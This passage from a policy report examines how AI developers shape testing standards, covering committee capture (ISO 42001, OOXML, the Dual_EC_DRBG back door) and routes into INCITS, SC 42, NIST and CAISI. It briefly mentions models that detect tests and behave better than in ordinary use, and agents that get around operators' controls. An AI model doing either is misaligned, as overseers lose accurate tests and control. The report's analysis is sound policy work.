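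The New Jersey reasoning would apply most naturally to an AI industry group that wrote a test, inspected developers against it and encouraged regulators to rely on the results. An ISO working group has less control, because it drafts text that countries must approve, and ISO does not certify companies. An engineer who lost an argument in that group about the number of attempts would have even less.

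### Whether outsiders notice observer status

ISO's website lists the countries that participate in each committee, the countries that observe it and the organisations in liaison. But it does not list the developers on a national mirror committee, and a developer's country may be a voting member even if the developer took no part in deciding the vote. The published standard does not show how each country voted.

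Other standards bodies also make it hard for the public to tell which members withheld support. The W3C did not name the 20 members that abstained in its vote on EME, so outsiders could not distinguish them from members that voted for or against it. An association can refuse a committee the "formal backing" sought under the ISO and IEC rules, but this has little effect on how the public sees the association unless someone announces the refusal.

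Regulators, other committee members and journalists who cover standards are more likely than most people to know what an observer is, and their opinions may matter most to a developer. The polls on the chemical industry suggest that everyone else pays less attention to such distinctions, since only people living near a plant distinguished one company from another. A buyer who picks a testing standard from a catalogue probably won't check who voted.

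Observer status alone is therefore unlikely to change what most outsiders infer. A published record of disagreement can help, as the blood-testing dispute shows. In July 1984 an 11-member federal study group split over the hepatitis test, and its report gave the minority's reasons for wanting it, so the judges could describe both sides twelve years later. The blood banks' association held its meetings in private and published no minutes, so members that disagreed with its policy would have had to say so publicly themselves. A developer that observes a committee because it objects to a one-attempt test would also have to make its objection public itself.

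## Whether developers' participation weakens standards

Companies can weaken a testing standard from inside a committee, though the evidence that they have done so in AI is mixed. In Europe, large technology firms pressed for an international management standard to count towards compliance with the AI Act. The dispute delayed work by more than a year, and the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. In an earlier cryptography case, a government agency supplied flawed text, and the committee kept it partly because too few members knew enough to challenge the agency.

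### How companies could weaken a test

The simplest way for a developer to weaken a standard is to propose a test that its own models already pass. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, describes the process in *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can send in its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. A developer that makes five attempts per test could offer its procedure in good faith, but the committee would then have a finished text describing a test with a 77% chance of missing a behaviour that appears in 5% of attempts.

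Developers can also persuade a committee to replace a numerical requirement with a procedural one. Instead of requiring 59 attempts, the standard might require a documented procedure for deciding how many to make, and a developer whose procedure specifies one attempt would comply. Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the European AI committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. But a process rule can be justified when methods change faster than a committee can revise the standard, so proposing one does not prove bad intent.

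A developer can weaken a standard's effect by delaying it, without changing the text. Until the standard exists, buyers cannot write it into contracts and regulators cannot refer to it. Delay is an awkward tactic for a company that wants the legal protection of a harmonised standard, because the company must wait for that protection too.

Large firms can also outnumber everyone else. A company with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees, and it may hire consultants where it has no office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seeing people from seven countries raise their hands with very similar opinions, then realising they all had the same line manager. Speakers at European committee meetings are identified by name and country, so a convenor could easily mistake one company's view for broad agreement.

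The last tactic is to raise rivals' costs. Suppose a large developer proposes 5,900 attempts instead of 59, but lets testers repeat a single prompt. The longer test could then miss as much as a single attempt would. It looks a hundred times stricter and costs about a hundred times as much, which a small developer may be unable to afford. A committee that judged proposals by how demanding they sounded would welcome it. An agreement of this kind among large developers could raise antitrust concerns, however. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no example of this tactic, and its sources complain of rules that are too light.

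### How their absence could weaken it

A committee without developers may write a test suited to models from two years earlier. If the committee publishes a fixed list of questions, newer models may detect the test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. People who work with unreleased models are likely to notice this first.

The test may also be impossible to run. A careful-sounding rule might require a biologist to supervise every attempt on every version of a model, even though a developer may produce new versions every few weeks. If nobody could comply, a regulator would probably start granting exceptions. An engineer from a developer could have pointed out the problem at the committee's first meeting and suggested which versions needed the full test.

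Committees do run short of expertise. James Davenport convenes a working group of JTC 21, the joint committee in which CEN and CENELEC write Europe's AI standards. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he marked the clause on measures of bias "help welcomed" and asked for more input, especially on the governance of datasets. He invited people to seek nomination by their national standards bodies or just send him papers.

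A committee may never take up a subject if no participant proposes it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out that ISO and IEC respond to proposals from members rather than setting their own agenda. By 2024, standards bodies had written mostly about AI in general rather than frontier models.

These arguments support including people who understand the tests, but those people need not work for a developer. The European Commission made a stronger claim for industry in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, defending companies' central role partly because they are the main users of harmonised standards. That is a reason to listen to companies about whether a test is practical, but it does little to justify trusting them on how strict the test should be.

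### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its participants, and its code of conduct restricts members from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore identified 143 participants by searching LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, adding others whom colleagues had named in posts, and finding a few more through conference profiles.

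| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

The report combines the first two groups and concludes that 55% of the identified members represent corporate interests. Over half of the corporate representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one representative. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

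The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved, so the sample covers at most about 70% of them. Corporate Europe Observatory says it could not confirm every membership but sees no reason to suspect bias in who reports being a member. One possible source of bias is that consultants find clients through LinkedIn and may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

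However, the European Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. It bases this on a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025, but does not give the exact share or the number of people who replied. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

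The result may depend heavily on how consultants are classified. If all 24 were counted as independents, the non-corporate share of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would rise from 45% to 62%. Neither classification is obviously right, because consultants do not have to declare who pays them.

Even an exact count would be a crude measure of influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. The small firms' association, SBS, convenes the working group on risk management and quality management, two of the most important subjects, but Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They must present their national committee's agreed position, though one participant said a delegate can still abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

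The companies also have the advantage of more money. The EU pays the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, and those grants cover all their standards work, not just AI. Hallensleben agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". The report includes no reply from the companies.

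Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness. In a May 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman wrote that the Commission's reply had clarified several aspects of its oversight. The inquiry is about whether the process is fair, so its outcome will not settle whether the standards are weak.

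### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage their AI work, is better evidence of influence than the head count. A Microsoft employee, Marta Janczarski, edited the standard at ISO and IEC and later edited the corresponding item in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use 42001 as the quality management standard under the AI Act.

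Other experts objected that ISO 42001 deals with an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. They also objected to its definition of risk, which means risk to the organisation rather than, as in the Act, risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO's definition, a company could weigh harm to other people against its own profit. This might let a frontier developer set a threshold by comparing the chance that its model helps someone make a weapon with the revenue it would lose by releasing the model later.

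The argument held up work on quality management for over a year. The committee then agreed to go through the text line by line and change whatever did not fit the Act. The Commission separately assessed ISO 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. If this was an attempt at capture, it failed on substance, because informed people objected and a public authority had the power to refuse the result. Buyers elsewhere who put an ISO standard into a contract have no such authority checking it.

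Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that companies had caused delays on purpose, to keep the work at ISO and IEC. There are more innocent explanations. *Standardised bias*, an article on European standards bodies and the AI Act, reports the argument that consensus may be impossible when stakeholders' interests diverge and the science is far from settled, as with detecting bias. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and might issue its own guidance to fill the gaps. By December 2025, two months before that reply, JTC 21 had already drawn up a new timetable with strict time limits on resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Such limits make stalling harder but also leave less time to deal with a good objection.

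Influence at ISO and IEC may be harder to detect because it comes earlier. Most of the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by mid-2025 were adopted from ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO and IEC standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of them worked for companies. The expert who sat on both committees said lobbying had kept many ISO and IEC texts at the level of recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". But the expert also said that nobody at ISO and IEC had challenged the definition of risk until it came up in Europe. So although the companies' presence explains who wrote the definition, it lasted partly because nobody there was willing to contest it.

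JTC 21's work for the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, not the testing of frontier models. The closest European evidence on those models is the code of practice. During drafting, providers of general-purpose models had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which other stakeholders did not attend. The finished code nevertheless requires independent evaluators, with exceptions. Someone would have to compare successive drafts to establish whether the workshops produced those exceptions.

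### Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the file format behind Microsoft Office documents. Microsoft and Ecma International, an industry standards group, submitted it to ISO and IEC under the old fast-track procedure, which sent a finished text straight to a vote by national standards bodies. ISO had already approved a competing format, the Open Document Format (ODF). The case is useful for studying what happens when a company asks a committee to adopt its existing practice, although it didn't involve a safety test.

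The objectors were numerous and well informed. Google (2007) argued that the format was incompatible with ODF. Google had built ODF into its own products, so it had a commercial reason to defend it. EDRi's *OOXML* reports that more than 45,000 people signed a petition against adoption.

The draft failed the first ballot, which closed on 2 September 2007. It needed approval from at least two-thirds of participating members and no more than a quarter of votes overall against it. Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* reproduces ISO figures showing that it missed both thresholds, with 53% approval among participating members and 26% negative votes overall.

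By then the parent committee, JTC 1, had 41 participating members. Leenaars (2007) counted 14 votes against among the "original 30" in *ooXML*, a message he sent to fellow Internet Society members a few days after the vote. He wondered how many more countries would join before the next stage, and noted that Ireland's vote counted the same as India's or China's. His figures suggest that 11 countries had joined late, but the late joiners did not decide this ballot. Even if the other 16 original members had all voted yes, approval among the 30 would have been only 53%.

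National committees drew complaints too. FFII's *OOXML fails to get approval, but ISO process continues* (2007), a statement from a group campaigning against the format, alleged that Microsoft had admitted buying votes in Sweden and that Portugal had turned away Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft admitted only that an employee had offered business partners incentives to join the Swedish committee, which it called a mistake. Sweden's standards body annulled its vote.

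National bodies had sent in about 3,500 comments, and delegates met for five days in February 2008 to resolve them. At eight hours a day, they had about 41 seconds per comment. Even if two-thirds of the comments were duplicates, they would have had only about two minutes for each of the rest.

Countries then had 30 days to reconsider their votes. The draft passed when that period closed on 29 March, with 75% of participating members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against (ISO, 2008).

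The 75% approval was 24 votes out of 32. Without the 11 latecomers, approval would have fallen below two-thirds only if at least nine of them voted yes and none voted no. They may have changed the result, but it is impossible to tell from the totals alone.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over procedure, including a February meeting where delegates disposed of most comments without discussing them. ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008 and published the standard that November.

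Another thousand comments would probably have changed nothing, because delegates could not get through the ones they had. But the draft would have failed if three of the 24 countries that voted yes had voted no, since approval would have dropped to 21 out of 32, or 65.6%. Informed objectors in three more mirror committees might have been enough if they could persuade the other members. Microsoft's supporters likewise needed only a handful of small committees to change the first result.

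### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody can guess. A random-number generator produces them by stretching a short secret into a long stream that looks random. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, supplied one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, to the committees that standardised it.

The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it computes

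output: *r* = *x*(*sQ*)

next secret: *s′* = *x*(*sP*)

where *sQ* means *Q* added to itself *s* times under the curve's rules, and *x*( ) takes the first coordinate of the resulting point. Working backwards from *r* to *s* is not feasible. But whoever picked the two points could have picked them so as to know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can recover the point *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

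*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next secret, and with it the person can predict all the generator's later output. The software discards 16 bits of each output, but the person can recover them by trying at most 65,536 possibilities.

Experts objected repeatedly, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, document.

| Date | Objection | Response |
|---|---|---|
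| 2005 | Niels Ferguson of Microsoft tells the American committee about the possible back door | An appendix lets users choose other points, but advises against it |
| March 2006 | Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian academic, shows that the output is biased | No change |
| May 2006 | Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in Eindhoven, call the generator insecure | NIST publishes the standard in June with the bias intact |
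| August 2007 | Ferguson and Dan Shumow describe the back door in public | NIST keeps the generator |
| November 2007 | The security writer Bruce Schneier urges people not to use it | NIST replies that it has no evidence anyone holds the secret numbers |

The position changed only in September 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked documents about an NSA programme to weaken encryption standards. NIST then told people to stop using the generator, and NIST (2014) lists its removal from the draft of the revised standard. By then, more than 50 validated cryptographic modules had implemented it.

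Some of the objections failed for procedural reasons. Gjøsteen's paper arrived in March 2006, after the comment period had closed on 1 February. But NIST acted on comments that arrived later that month from Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop. Fixing the bias would have meant discarding more of each output. That would also have closed the back door, which nobody had yet described publicly.

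The deeper problem was that NIST trusted the NSA. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, reviewed the affair for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, a 2014 report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He found that NIST had no expert in elliptic curves on its staff at the time. He thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether a back door existed, but should have asked whether to standardise anything that could contain one.

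John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, gives a similar account in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015). He blames poor record-keeping and an insular editing committee that ignored or played down outside feedback. Someone on that committee also championed the generator, and members wanted existing products to comply with the finished standard. The same wish would help a developer argue for the test it already runs.

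More outside comments would probably not have helped, since the outsiders were right and NIST overrode them, but another expert on the editing committee might have. Felten observes that successful standards committees often accept a proposal with one determined backer if it "seems harmless", and an independent specialist in elliptic curves could have explained why this one was not. The specialist would also have had to be willing to speak up. Two committee participants from Certicom, a company with patents in the field, had discovered the back door by January 2005 but apparently did not report it to the committee.

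ISO may have offered a better chance to keep Dual_EC_DRBG out of a standard. In 2003 its committee had a draft without the generator, and 19 of the 24 countries voting had approved that draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included the generator. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. Any other country could have fought the replacement during those two years, but its delegates would have needed to know what was wrong with the generator. Ferguson and Shumow did not explain the back door publicly until 2007.

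## Official standards work open to developers and evaluators

In late 2026, developers and evaluators could contribute to official AI standards work in the United States, in Europe, and at ISO and IEC, but little of it dealt with tests for dangerous capabilities. The closest projects were a new American framework for frontier AI, a NIST group on chemical and biological security, and the US government's testing of unreleased models. The other projects covered general test methods, company management or the security of AI systems.

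### INCITS 594202x

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) writes American technology standards under ANSI's accreditation. In June 2026 it invited companies, government, academics and civil society to help write INCITS 594202x, a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI. ANSI gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of these risks, and says the work will cover the full life cycle of risk management.

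The project was at an early stage, and the June announcement did not include a draft. In July, the Frontier Model Forum's director was due to moderate a conference session on the subject with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

The drafters might require at least 59 varied attempts before a developer rules out a behaviour, or they might require only a written testing policy.

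Any organisation directly and materially affected by an INCITS committee's work may join the committee (INCITS, 2021). A newcomer attends one meeting without a vote, then gains a vote once it has signed the membership agreement, paid the fee and attended one of the next two meetings. In a new committee, everyone who attends the first or second meeting counts as a voting member.

Each organisation has one vote, whatever its size. According to INCITS's *Membership Info*, a single fee covers one principal representative and as many alternates as the organisation likes. A developer could therefore send a biologist, a statistician and a lawyer to argue its case, while a small evaluator sent the same engineer to every meeting, but their votes would count equally.

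In 2024 INCITS charged $2,275 a year for a seat on a technical committee, with lower fees for small firms and educational bodies and no fee for liaison members. Staff time costs far more. If an engineer costs her employer $200,000 a year, a quarter of her time costs $50,000. An evaluator that would rather not vote on a standard it may later audit against could ask about joining as a non-voting member, such as an advisory member or a liaison from another organisation.

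INCITS's Executive Board must approve the committee's work. A board seat cost $46,000 in 2024 for a producer with annual revenue above $25 million and $11,100 for a smaller one, according to INCITS. Before the board votes on an American standard, the draft goes out for public review, so organisations can also comment without joining.

ANSI requires that no single interest dominate the board. By its traditional measure, no category of member may make up more than a third of a body that deals with safety-related standards. But INCITS puts hardware producers, software producers and companies that make both into three separate categories. If each category had 30% of the seats, producers would hold 90% of the board without exceeding the one-third limit. INCITS doesn't have to check for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

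These rules date from 2021. INCITS's *Announcements* invited comments on a revised version until 2 January 2026, so applicants should ask which rules now apply.

### The American mirror committee

INCITS's *Groups* lists its AI committee as the US mirror committee for SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, so it also sets the US position there. Any member may discuss that position, but only organisations that count as "U.S. National Interested Parties" may vote on it. ANSI's announcement of the frontier AI framework quotes the INCITS committee's chair, so the same committee is probably responsible for the framework. If so, an American evaluator could pay one fee and vote on both the framework and the US response to SC 42's testing documents.

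Large companies are well represented. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 list of participants, includes Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, alongside NIST and the National Security Agency. It also includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so a small non-profit concerned with extreme risks can join. The committee's officers at the time came from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft, according to INCITS's *AI*.

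Members can choose how much to do. In an earlier call for participants, INCITS said that members may just monitor the work or comment on drafts, and that all of them may attend SC 42's international meetings. A developer that only wants to know what is coming could pay the fee and not comment, although its name would still appear on the list.

### Testing a model and certifying a company

A company can manage its risks correctly on paper and still release a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard at the centre of the European dispute, covers how an organisation runs its AI work. Auditors certifying a company against it examine policies, responsibilities and records, whereas a testing standard covers the model itself.

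If a developer's written procedure calls for one attempt per test and its staff always follow it, an auditor could truthfully certify that the company does what it says. But the tests would miss most dangerous behaviours that occur rarely, so a buyer would be wrong to treat the certificate as evidence about the model.

Management standards are still useful because somebody has to decide what happens when a model fails a test. They also go out of date more slowly than test questions. INCITS 594202x is titled as a management framework, but its drafters could add testing requirements.

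*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* recommends a worldwide body for standards that need the broadest participation, such as shared methods for interpretability (the study of how a model works inside), and a smaller group of countries for safety thresholds for frontier models. By that reasoning, SC 42 should write standards for methods rather than thresholds, which is roughly what it is doing.

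### SC 42's testing documents

SC 42 is publishing its documents on testing as parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series. The four most relevant are all Technical Specifications.

| Part | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Second draft submitted for approval in February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Project registered in April 2025, still in development in August 2026 |
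| 8 | Quality of generative text systems | Working-group draft in June 2026 |

Part 2, which ISO (2025) sells for 159 Swiss francs, explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers start from the risks a system poses and choose test methods to suit them.

Part 3 describes ways to check an AI system, including mathematical proof, simulation and evaluation. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to hold a ballot on starting a project with this title. ISO/IEC registered the second draft at the approval stage on 6 February 2026, and ISO (2026) was still selling it as a draft in August, more than four years after SC 42's decision. That pace is a poor sign for anyone hoping that the committee will keep up with frontier models.

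Part 7 covers red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. ISO/IEC describes the document as guidance on identifying risks and lines of attack, then planning and carrying out the assessment. If the 36-month limit on ISO projects runs from Part 7's registration, the committee has until April 2028 to finish it.

An engineer who wants to work on Part 7 has to find the right national group. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from the German national body DIN, lists a joint working group of SC 42 and the committee on software and systems engineering as the drafter. In Germany, the matching group is the one on trustworthiness. Other countries may divide the work differently, and any fee depends on the national body.

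Singapore proposed Part 8, which focuses on benchmarks and red teaming, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. It covers systems that produce text from text prompts. ISO says the document is about quality assessment, "which encompasses safety", and includes the analysis and documentation of results. BSI published the proposal's scope and purpose on a public page, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which a British evaluator could read without joining a committee.

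Part 8 looks like the better place to ask for a minimum number of attempts, because its scope includes requirements as well as guidance. It builds on Part 7, so a weak account of red teaming in Part 7 could carry over. Both parts were still with working groups. Observer countries have no vote on a Technical Specification, so a developer that lost the argument in a working group could not count on them to help block the result.

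These documents are general in scope. A tester could use the red-teaming guidance to find out whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a shop's chatbot can be provoked into insulting customers. SC 42 is therefore writing methods that apply to dangerous capabilities, but users of the documents will probably have to decide which capabilities to test for and what level of each is too high.

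### Liaison organisations at SC 42

By June 2026, ISO listed 26 category A liaisons and three category C liaisons for SC 42, up from 19 and two in November 2024. The Frontier Model Forum was not among them, so developers could not send experts to the working groups through it.

MLCommons, an association that builds AI benchmarks, may be the most useful entry for testing. It is in category A, as are the Partnership on AI, IEEE, ETSI, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. The TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies, is in category C, along with the European Parliament and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

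A developer could join one of these associations as well as its national mirror committee. A non-profit evaluator with no members of its own could also work through an association, but the other members might include the developers that would pay for extra test attempts.

### Europe and IEEE

The standards that JTC 21, the European committee, is writing for the AI Act don't cover dangerous-capability testing. A developer or evaluator that still wants to contribute joins through a European country's mirror committee, and any fee depends on the country. A developer with no European office may struggle to find a national body that will accept it. A non-profit could also take part, without a vote, through one of the associations the EU funds, or send a paper to a working-group convenor, as Davenport invited people to do.

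However, an SC 42 text on testing could later be used in European standards. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 set up a group in 2022, and renewed it in 2023, to look for projects it could develop jointly with JTC 21 under a cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN. A developer that improved SC 42's red-teaming document might therefore also improve a European standard, even without a representative on the European committee, though a weak clause in the document could carry over too.

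ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, admits companies and other organisations directly. Members, unlike observers, can vote, and fees depend on a member's type and size. ETSI's AI work has concentrated on protecting AI systems from attackers. That suits an evaluator who specialises in cyber security, but a model that is very hard to steal or tamper with can still explain to its users how to attack a power station.

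Anyone with an account at IEEE, the engineers' association, can sign up to "follow" or "participate in" the work of its AI Standards Committee. Following suits people who want the information without a role in decisions. IEEE's *How to Participate* asks both followers and participants to declare their affiliation. IEEE has separate rules for working groups of individuals and working groups of organisations. In a group of individuals, an engineer from a developer votes as an individual, and the other members know who employs her.

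The IEEE committee covers machine learning in general. IEEE's list of current projects, *Active PARs*, includes a guide to splitting computing tasks between the cloud and devices at the edge of a network. A developer interested in testing for dangerous capabilities would probably have to propose a project there rather than join an existing one.

### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST's consortium is easier to join than a formal committee, but its work is harder for outsiders to see. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from its name and reorganised it into six task groups:

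- **Zero Draft:** prepares NIST's first draft of a testing standard.
- **Annotation for AI Risks and Validity:** develops tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts.
- **Evaluation and Measurement Methods:** identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- **BENGAL:** works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and attacks on language models.
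- **Documentation Cards:** prepares templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- **Chemical and Biological Security:** shares ways of measuring and evaluating AI that are relevant to those fields.

The Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST restarted from the old consortium, deals directly with dangerous capabilities. Its stated purpose is to share insights, so members shouldn't expect it to produce a standard. The Zero Draft group is more likely to affect one. NIST wants the draft to be as thorough as possible, although its outline described a high-level framework without prescriptive methods. A member that got a clause on repeated attempts into the first text would have an advantage when a formal committee received the draft, though the committee could still remove the clause.

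An organisation applies with a letter of interest describing its expertise and what it would contribute, such as test methods, data or models. For example, a developer could offer a model for the group to experiment on, and a non-profit evaluator could offer a way to measure how often the model misbehaves. NIST will not treat the letter as proprietary, so it should not contain anything secret. NIST estimates that applying takes about five minutes, and will probably review new applicants twice a year. Its invitation does not mention a fee or a vote.

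By October, NIST's invitation used "super intelligence" in place of "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order had directed agencies to make the change, and it calls the group the NIST SI Consortium. It also mentions a Task Group 8 on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, so NIST may have added groups since May. Members of Task Group 8 gave feedback on ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. Consortium members can therefore comment on government guidance about dangerous behaviour, but this doesn't show whether their comments changed it.

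Outsiders have little chance of finding out what NIST's AI consortium did. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium had about 280 members and that NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or achievements.

### Public comments to NIST

When NIST asks for comments on a draft, anyone can respond for free and without joining an organization. In 2024, for example, it requested comments on four AI documents at once, including one on generative AI (NIST, 2024). Commenters have no vote and NIST decides what to change, so a developer's objection to a weak test may have no effect.

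However, comments can leave a public record. NIST's request about securing AI agents drew filings that anyone can read on a government website. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) used them to describe what different filers wanted. Okta and Twilio were among a large group that wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities. If a developer and an evaluator had both filed comments on the number of test attempts, a reader could compare their arguments.

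Responding to NIST's requests for comment may suit a small evaluator best. The evaluator can spend a week writing one careful submission that explains why running a test only once misses rare behaviours, then go back to testing models. But it has to wait for NIST to ask about a relevant subject.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests frontier models for the US government. On 5 May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may provide versions with some or all safeguards removed. By the time it signed these agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

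These tests examine dangerous capabilities more directly than any of the committees do. A model that refuses to discuss a weapon may still be able to explain how to build it, and testers can check this more easily when the refusals are switched off. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from several agencies taking part.

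A developer that has an agreement with CAISI contributes a model and learns from the results, but it does not join a standards committee or vote on anything. A non-profit evaluator has no frontier model to submit but may be able to work with CAISI in another way. Edwards mentions a CAISI partnership with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

CAISI's findings could help people who write standards, if they can see them. If its testers measured how often a dangerous behaviour appeared, a committee could use the figure without relying on a developer's word. But the center has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November it also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Its budget was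 $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the government might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Either way, a developer that relied on CAISI to pass its knowledge to standards committees would be taking a considerable risk.

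### Routes that reach dangerous-capability testing

| Route | Stage | Who may join | Cost | Vote | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x | Recruiting in June 2026 | Affected organisations | $2,275 a year in 2024, with reductions | One per organisation | Cyber and biological threats in scope |
| SC 42, red teaming and generative text | In development in mid-2026 | Experts, through national bodies or liaisons | Depends on the body | National bodies only | General methods |
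| JTC 21 | Timetable redrawn by December 2025 | Experts, mainly through European national bodies | Depends on the body | National bodies only | No |
| ETSI | Continuing work on AI security | Organisations | Depends on the member | Members, not observers | Mainly attacks on AI systems |
| IEEE AI committee | Several active projects | Individuals or organisations, depending on the group | Account needed to follow | Depends on the group | Not its main subject |
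| NIST AI Consortium | Open to new members | Organisations with relevant expertise | None stated | None stated | Yes, in the chemical and biological group |
| Comments to NIST | Varies by draft | Anyone | Free | No | If the draft covers them |
| CAISI agreements | Signed in May 2026 | Developers | None stated | No | Yes, by testing models |

A non-profit evaluator that can staff only one committee should look first at INCITS 594202x. Its scope includes dangerous capabilities, it started without an existing draft, and a small organisation's vote counts as much as a large developer's. The main risk is that the members write a framework about company procedures and leave testing to each developer. The evaluator would then have spent its time on a management standard, and might do better to argue for repeated attempts in the SC 42 group working on generative text.

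A developer has the resources to use several routes, and its most valuable contribution is probably evidence that nobody else has. It could let CAISI test a model with the safeguards off, then give the INCITS committee the developer's own figures on how often a behaviour appeared. It would have to leave out details that might help an attacker, but the committee needs only the rate to work out how many attempts a test requires.

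## Bodies run by developers and evaluators

Developers and evaluators have also formed their own organisations, which can publish a test without waiting for countries to vote. Each one decides who may join and who approves its documents. In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still planning the most ambitious one, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would write testing rules and perhaps run the tests.

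### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Only companies that develop and deploy frontier models can join, which excludes evaluators and government institutes. Its members fund the forum and run its board.

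Outsiders can work with the forum without having a say in its reports. Its AI Safety Fund, which began with more than $10 million from the founders and philanthropists, pays outside researchers to study subjects such as evaluation methods. An evaluator could accept a grant to measure rare behaviours and still have no influence over whether the forum recommends one attempt or 59.

In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one company finds a prompt that raises the rate of a behaviour from 5% to 50%, the others could add it to their own tests within days. A standards committee can't use the finding unless a member publishes it, and some prompts are too dangerous to publish.

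### Appia and MLCommons

In June 2026, OpenAI backed the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. OpenAI expects it to turn existing international standards into practical assessment criteria, so that third parties can check whether a model conforms and others can reuse the evidence. If an ISO standard required "a sufficient number of attempts", Appia would have to specify the number for assessors. It could choose 59 or one, so its drafters might have more influence over the test than the ISO committee had.

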